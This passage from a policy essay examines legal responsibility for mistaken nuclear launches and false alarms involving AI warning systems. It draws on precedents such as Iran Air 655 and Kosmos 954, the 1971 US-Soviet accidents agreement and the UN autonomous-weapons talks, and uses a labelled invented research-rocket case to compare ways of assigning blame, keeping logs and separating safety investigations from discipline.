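The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. It soon offered money to the families, but the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that international law did not require compensation for harm incidental to a lawful use of force. Iran sued at the ICJ in May 1989, relying on civil aviation treaties and later also on the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction.

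The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on jurisdiction or the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The payment was ex gratia, meaning the United States did not admit legal liability.

The families waited more than seven years for the settlement, and no court ruled on whether an honest mistake would have excused the attack. The settlement shows that a state may pay for a deadly error while denying that it is legally required to. It is weak evidence of a legal duty to pay, because the payment was structured to avoid creating one.

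In January 2020 Iran made a similar error when its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, and killed 176 people. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* suggests strict liability for states in such cases, which would make them responsible even if the mistake was reasonable.

### Liability without fault

A 1972 convention on damage from space objects already contains a rule of this kind. A state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's satellite in space, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. The rule is stricter for damage on the ground because people there did not choose to accept the risks of space, as states that operate satellites did.

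| Basis of the claim | What the victim's government must show | What can defeat it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Damage caused by carelessness or intent | Proof that the other state took proper care | Two satellites collide |
| Wrongful act | Attributable conduct that broke an obligation | A recognised defence, such as lawful self-defence | A missile hits a country after a false alarm |
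| Absolute liability | Damage caused by the other state's object | Gross negligence or intent on the victim's side | A satellite falls on a farm |

Absolute liability would remove most of the arguments about AI. The victim's government would not need the model's test results, and nobody would have to decide whether a president's mistake was reasonable. But the 1972 convention probably does not impose absolute liability for nuclear missiles. An intercontinental missile passes through space without entering orbit, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes it a "space object".

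Even when liability is absolute, states can bargain over compensation. In January 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting liability.

A promise of absolute liability should cost little for a government that is confident in its safeguards. Suppose a mistaken strike would cause $1 trillion of damage (an invented figure). If the risk of one is 1 in 10,000,000 a year, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million a year, still very little for a nuclear power. But a government might fear one ruinous claim far more than these averages suggest, or doubt its own estimate of the risk.

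Past experience suggests that states would struggle to agree on a liability convention for nuclear weapons. A 1962 convention would have made the operators of nuclear-powered ships absolutely liable for nuclear damage, up to a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union objected to the inclusion of warships, and the convention never came into force. Nuclear-armed states would have more to lose from a convention on weapons. Some non-nuclear states might also dislike it if setting compensation for accidents seemed to make the weapons more acceptable.

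Enforcement would be harder still. Of the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, only Britain accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent. A new convention could give the court jurisdiction or create its own tribunal, but a state that refused to pay could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce the judgment. Under the 1972 convention, a claims commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

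A narrower rule has better prospects. It could cover accidents that do not start a war, such as a missile that falls without exploding or plutonium that spreads from a damaged warhead. The bills would be closer in size to the one for Kosmos 954, and prompt payment could help convince the other government that the event was an accident.

### The duty to warn

Compensation comes too late to stop an accident from becoming a war. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union instead sets duties that apply within minutes. Its provisions have different triggers.

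- Under Article 2, each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
- Under Article 3, each must notify the other if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system, and the event could create such a risk.
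- Under Article 5, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act so as to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. It may inform the other side but does not have to.

An accidental launch caused by AI would clearly fall under Article 2. The duty to destroy the weapon would achieve little, because armed American missiles have no destruct charges, but a phone call to the other government could still save lives. It is less clear which duties apply to a false alarm. If a model reports missiles that do not exist, the state using it could say that it detected no "objects" and suffered no interference. Only the optional notice in Article 5 would then apply. Each government also judges for itself, at least initially, whether an event could create a risk of war.

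The agreement still appears to be in force. It has no end date, Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaties, and neither side is known to have withdrawn. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but this did not affect the agreement.

In 2007, India and Pakistan made a similar agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons. Failing to give a notice that either agreement requires would be a wrongful act even if no damage followed, because damage is not a general condition of responsibility under the commentary to the 2001 articles.

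### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed responsibility for machines mainly at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties, all but North Korea, and any of those eight could have blocked the text because the convention works by consensus. China and Russia have separately said that responsibility stays with humans.

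The principle isn't legally binding, but it would embarrass a government that later blamed its software. In a report adopted in 2022, the convention's expert group also repeated that wrongful acts involving such weapons engage the state's responsibility. This confirms existing law without adding a new duty.

The May 2025 version of the experts' working draft, known as the rolling text, would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a person's intervention. If a binding treaty contained that requirement, a state could commit a wrongful act by fielding a weapon without such control, even before the weapon harmed anyone.

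Before states met in Geneva in November 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) explained that they would consider what could form the basis of an instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press).

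The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes as softened. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

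Even a binding protocol would have little direct effect on nuclear command, because the convention covers conventional weapons and a model that only raises an alarm does not engage a target. The protocol would be useful mostly as an example. States that had agreed on what human control of a drone requires would find it harder to claim that human control of a nuclear missile cannot be defined.

### Can a pledge bind a state?

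A government can bind itself by a public statement without signing a treaty. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had a legal duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly said that it would. The court inferred from their words and the circumstances that France intended to be bound. In 2006 the International Law Commission advised that such a promise is binding only if it is clear and specific, and that courts should interpret a doubtful one narrowly.

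Most pledges of human control would probably fail this test. The American posture review states a policy that a later president can change. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents had the authority to bind their countries, but they affirmed a "need" to maintain human control without promising to do so. An oral promise can be binding, but Bessent's account of the 2026 understanding is even weaker evidence because it is one side's description of a conversation.

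The joint paper by France, Britain and the United States is the best candidate for a legally binding commitment. The three states wrote that they "will maintain" human control and involvement, and they presented the paper to the other parties to a treaty. But they called its contents "principles and responsible practices", which suggests a political commitment, and they did not define the "critical" actions it covers. A court would struggle to say what France or Britain had specifically promised to do.

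Repeated pledges could eventually support a rule of customary law, which requires both consistent practice and a belief that the law demands it. States' practice inside warning centres is secret, and no nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23, so there is little evidence of such a belief.

The pledges could still matter in a dispute about a mistaken launch. If a government claimed that its mistake was reasonable, the victim could point to that government's earlier promise that people would control the information reaching its leader. A government that let an alarm go out when nobody could check it would have failed to meet its own standard.

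## Assigning duties before a failure

A court could hold a government to that standard only after a mistaken launch, when a judgment would achieve little and there might be no courts left. The threat of later punishment also gives people little reason to take care. Suppose an engineer can save a month by skipping a test, and the chance that this will lead to a nuclear war is one in a million (an invented figure). Even if a 20-year prison sentence were certain to follow the war, the expected prison time would be about ten minutes. If inspectors instead had an even chance of noticing the missing test each year, a fine of one month's pay would cost the engineer about two weeks' pay on average.

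On this argument, people should therefore be held responsible for peacetime duties, such as running that test, and for near misses, which are failures that could have led to a launch but did not. After a near miss there are witnesses, records and a working government.

Leaders probably do respond to the prospect of blame, because they care how history will remember them, but it can push them either way. A president who doubts an alarm may fear being remembered for ordering a needless war, or for doing nothing while the missiles came in. Blame also falls mostly on visible choices. Survivors would ask why the president gave the order, but few would ask which rockets were in the training data of a model that the government bought six years earlier. Fear of blame may make a leader careful during a warning, but it does little to improve the earlier choices that led to the false warning. It would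 do more if leaders had to sign their names to those choices.

### An invented case: the research rocket

On 25 January 1995, officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station detected what looked like a four-stage missile off northern Norway. Its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. A month earlier, the scientists launching it had asked Norway's foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error probably kept the message from Russian officials, whereas the US European Command says Russia knew about the launch but did not tell its radar technicians.

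Accounts also differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says the alarm is highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin that day and that officials could plausibly have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at about three out of ten.

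The following case is invented, though it borrows the rocket and the lost notice from a real incident. A contractor trains a nuclear-armed state's warning model mostly on simulated missile launches, with hardly any research rockets. A neighbouring country gives three weeks' notice of a research launch, but the notice stays in a foreign ministry inbox. When the rocket rises, the model classifies it as a missile and the display shows 97% confidence. The duty officer does not know that this number measures how closely the rocket resembles the simulated missiles. The officer sees no original sensor data and releases the missile report, as the rules require. A commander puts the bombers on alert. A rival state notices the crews preparing and sends its mobile missiles out of their bases.

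Eleven minutes after the first report, radar shows the rocket flying away, and the commander cancels the alert. Neither side launches anything, but the rival takes another hour to be sure, and in that time two of its soldiers die when a missile truck overturns on an icy road.

| Decision | Who made it | What that person could have known | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train mostly on simulations | Contractor's chief engineer | Research rockets fly regularly and were almost absent from the data | List of training data; minutes of the design review |
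| Certify the model | Head of the military testing office | No test included a research rocket | Test plan and results |
| Buy it with a display that hides the sensor data | Procurement official | Officers would have no way to check an alarm | Contract; signed acceptance of known limits |
| Leave the launch notice in the inbox | Foreign ministry desk officer | The notice had arrived, and warning crews might need it | Message log |
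| Release the report | Duty officer | Radar had not confirmed it; little else | Recording of the screen and of each button press |
| Put bombers on alert | Commander | Only one kind of sensor had reported, and there was no crisis | Recording of the conference |
| Wait to call the rival | Commander and political leaders | The rival could see the bombers | Hotline log |
| Send out mobile missiles | Rival's commander | The bombers were preparing, but not why | Rival's own records, which it may never release |

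Better decisions in several of these rows could have prevented the alert. The duty officer had less information than almost anyone else and only minutes to use it. Three of the decisions came years before the launch, so an inquiry that collected only that morning's records would miss them.

### Three ways to divide the responsibility

The simplest scheme holds the last person who could have stopped the error responsible for all of it. In the rocket case this would probably be the duty officer, although the commander could also have refused to alert the bombers. The scheme is quick, everyone knows in advance who will be held responsible, and a person who expects to answer for everything may be more careful. Navies have long treated ships' captains roughly this way.

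A collision in 2017 shows how much such a verdict can leave out. The American destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy's investigation blamed the crew for complacency and for not knowing their systems well enough. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer, who was responsible for training on the navigation system, with dereliction of duty. But federal transport investigators found that the ship's new touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. In one backup mode, other stations could unilaterally take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station had it. According to press reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the controls had faced any known consequences.

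If warning officers are held responsible for every false alarm, they have a reason to hold back reports of real attacks, and the contractor has no reason to add research rockets to the training data.

Under a second scheme, each party answers for its own duty in design, certification, purchase, operation or command. DiNapoli's 2026 proposals offer a basis for this, though they concern how the Pentagon selects targets, not nuclear command. He would call control meaningful if a person could understand and shape a system's outcomes, and he wants the Pentagon to use this test instead of asking whether a human is in the loop. People can exercise such control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the whole system, and less control in one role requires more in the others.

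He uses the example of a drone to show how responsibility would follow from assigned duties. A commander orders the drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was too broad, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

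By this reasoning, the contractor in the rocket example answers for the gap in the training data, and the testing office answers for not finding it. If the contractor disclosed the gap but the procurement official kept it from the crews, that official answers for withholding it. The duty officer answers only for the checks that the display allowed. The commander has to explain why one unconfirmed report in a quiet period justified an alert.

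DiNapoli's claim that meaningful control ensures accountability is too strong, because a necessary task may not be assigned to anyone. Perhaps no rule specified who should pass launch notices from the foreign ministry to the warning centre, in which case neither the desk officer nor anyone else breached a duty. One solution is to make whoever approves a system for service responsible by default for any necessary task they did not assign.

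DiNapoli's idea that stronger control in one role can make up for weaker control in another also needs a limit. He argues that people can understand a system by testing it even if they can't explain how it works, just as Kepler described the planets' motion before Newton explained it. But Kepler had observations of real planets, while developers can't test a warning model on real nuclear attacks, so good test results can't justify removing the officer. Developers can test the model on real research rockets, which makes the contractor's omission harder to excuse. DiNapoli acknowledges that the Red Cross doubts that control during development can make up for little or no control in operation.

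A third scheme makes the state strictly liable, so that it pays for the damage whether or not anyone was careless, and then settles internally who bears the cost. The soldiers' families would receive compensation, whereas they might get nothing under the existing law of state responsibility because the alert may not have broken any rule. The state might object that its rival overreacted, so strict liability would need a rule for sharing the cost in such cases. The greater weakness is that a defence ministry can easily afford compensation for two deaths, so nobody in the office that caused the error has a reason to change anything unless that office has to pay.

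| Scheme | Fairness | Incentives | Feasibility under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last human answers for everything | Poor: the officer answers for training data they never saw | Officers may hold back true warnings; designers have no reason to improve | Easy: the government can punish one person without discussing the model |
| Each party answers for its own duty | Good, if each duty matches what the person could know and do | Everyone has a reason to do their part, though perhaps no more than that | Hard: investigators need secret records from several organisations |
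| The state is strictly liable and settles internally | Good for foreign victims; uncertain for individuals | Weak unless the cost reaches the responsible office | Fairly easy: the victim needs no secret files, but the state can hide what it did internally |

Strict liability is compatible with separate duties, because a state could pay its rival without argument and still hold its own officials to their duties. Making the last human answer for everything is hard to combine with separate duties, because the other parties can treat the matter as closed once the government has dismissed the duty officer. Separate duties seem the best basis for dividing responsibility inside the state, but only if investigators can find out who did what.

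### Names and logs

Each duty needs a named official, because a duty that belongs to an office in general is easy to evade. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. The president would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and state that it is lawful and necessary for national security and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Certain congressional committees would receive notice soon afterwards, and later reports of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the president's time, Cabinet members could sign for their own departments.

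Deeks bases her proposal on the American law on covert action, which makes the president directly accountable for each secret operation. Her examples of high-risk AI include tools that could start a nuclear war by themselves. The warning model in the rocket case could not do that, but it would probably fall under her broader category of tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life.

A leader's signature would make that leader answerable for adopting the model, but it would not show who skipped a test. The engineer, the tester and the procurement official would therefore each have to sign for their own part. The tester should also have nothing to gain from the purchase. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's later book, points out that chief AI officers at national security agencies must both promote AI and ensure that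 it is well tested. Patel suggests separating these jobs, but warns that the people doing the checking might then lose touch with operations.

She also doubts that the covert action model fits AI. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can report, but a system that supports commanders may run all day. Congress would have to decide which decisions or incidents it wanted reported. For nuclear warning, a workable trigger for reporting might be any machine-generated report that led a commander to change the readiness of forces. This would cover the invented alert but exclude the thousands of harmless detections that crews dismiss each year.

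DiNapoli notes that any thorough assessment of responsibility has to start with traceability and record-keeping. No log is completely tamper-proof, but engineers can make tampering obvious. For each entry, a program computes a short code called a hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. The warning centre could send the latest hash to an outside body every hour. If someone then rewrote the log, its hashes would no longer match those the outside body held. A hash reveals nothing useful about the text behind it, so the outside body would not learn any secrets.

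This method can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left anything out. An officer could log a check that never took place. The system should therefore automatically record the screen and the officer's actions, and keep the sensor data and the exact version of the model.

### An inquiry inside the double black box

The main obstacle for investigators is what Deeks's book calls a "double black box". According to Patel, it results when secretive national security agencies use opaque AI. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps outsiders from learning what happened, and the inner box is the model, whose behaviour even insiders struggle to explain.

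Each box makes the other harder to open. In the rocket case, Congress might hear that bombers went on alert but not that a model raised the alarm, so it would have no reason to ask about the training data. Patel reports Deeks's view that Congress may not even know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers inside the outer box may also be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it.

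Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that at a panel on the book in September 2025, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. In one respect, a model may be easier to investigate than older equipment. After the false alarm of June 1980, engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail again. A frozen model should give the same result whenever investigators feed it the same data. They could then change the data slightly, such as by removing one of the rocket's stages, and see when the confidence score drops. This could show which harmless objects the model mistakes for missiles, though it would not explain the model's internal workings.

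Such experiments require investigators with security clearances who don't work for the officials under investigation. Patel considers Deeks's suggestion of an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information. A board for military AI would need far more staff and money than that one has, and Patel wrote while the administration was cutting oversight staff. Congress could require minimum staffing and have internal overseers report directly to its committees.

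The board's findings would do little good if only a few officials read them. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release, and the public has read redacted versions. The board could likewise report that a warning model had mistaken a research rocket for a missile without revealing how the sensors work. An enemy might still learn that such a rocket could fool the system, so the board might have to wait to publish until engineers had fixed the fault.

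### Separating learning from blame

Civil aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who is to blame. Under the international rules on air-accident investigation, *Annex 13* (2024) of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings on blame or liability must be separate. A mechanic who fears prosecution has good reason to stay silent about a mistake, and other airlines may then repeat it.

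India handled its accidental missile launch of 2022 differently. The court of inquiry had to establish the facts "including fixing responsibility for the incident", according to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*. Witnesses who helped explain the accident were therefore also supplying evidence that could end careers, including their own. The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*, an opinion article, expressed hope that the lessons would spread and that the matter would not end with three dismissals. It also asked how the government's two explanations of the launch fitted together, which an independent safety report could have answered. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India announced findings from its own inquiry.

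For the rocket case, a state could run two separate processes. The safety board would interview everyone and would be barred from passing their statements to a disciplinary body. The disciplinary body would work from the signed duties and the logs, so the head of testing could not escape the consequences of an omitted test by confessing it to the safety board. People who falsified records would lose the protection for their statements. Some guilty people would probably still avoid punishment because the best evidence against them would be their own testimony. That seems acceptable in a system where the next false alarm could be much worse.

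Aviation's investigation rules are weakest in the cases most like a nuclear failure. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that accidents involving defence, intelligence or suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. In March 2026, ICAO amended the rules after some states had ended investigations or handed them entirely to other organisations. From November 2028, investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance also suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation to another state or invite outside observers.

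No nuclear power is likely to let a foreign government investigate its warning centre. An allied observer is more plausible, at least for the United States and Britain, which already share nuclear secrets. Unrestricted access to evidence is the more useful rule to copy, because a country could grant it to a domestic board without showing the files to foreigners.

### People who report errors early

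If one of the contractor's testers had noticed and reported, two years before the rocket flew, that the training data contained almost no research rockets, the report could have prevented the incident. Earlier testing and later reporting complement each other. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University urged lawmakers to combine tests of civilian AI before release with reports of harmful events afterwards.

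The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes extending whistleblower protection to people who report unsafe practices in an AI system's development or planned deployment. That would cover the tester but might not cover a duty officer who reports that a model already in service keeps mistaking harmless rockets for missiles, so a rule for nuclear command should also cover systems in use. Both should be able to report directly to the cleared board. Otherwise the tester might report to the manager who wants to deliver on time, and the officer to the commander who asked for the system.

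Legal protection may not be enough if officials expect punishment for unwelcome news. Lederman told the panel that, under the Trump administration, people in the intelligence community had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or be fired. If that is right, an officer would need unusual courage to report that a system the president had personally approved does not work. Deeks's signed determination could make this worse, because a leader who has signed for a model has a reputation to protect. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the board to send serious reports to congressional committees and the president at the same time.
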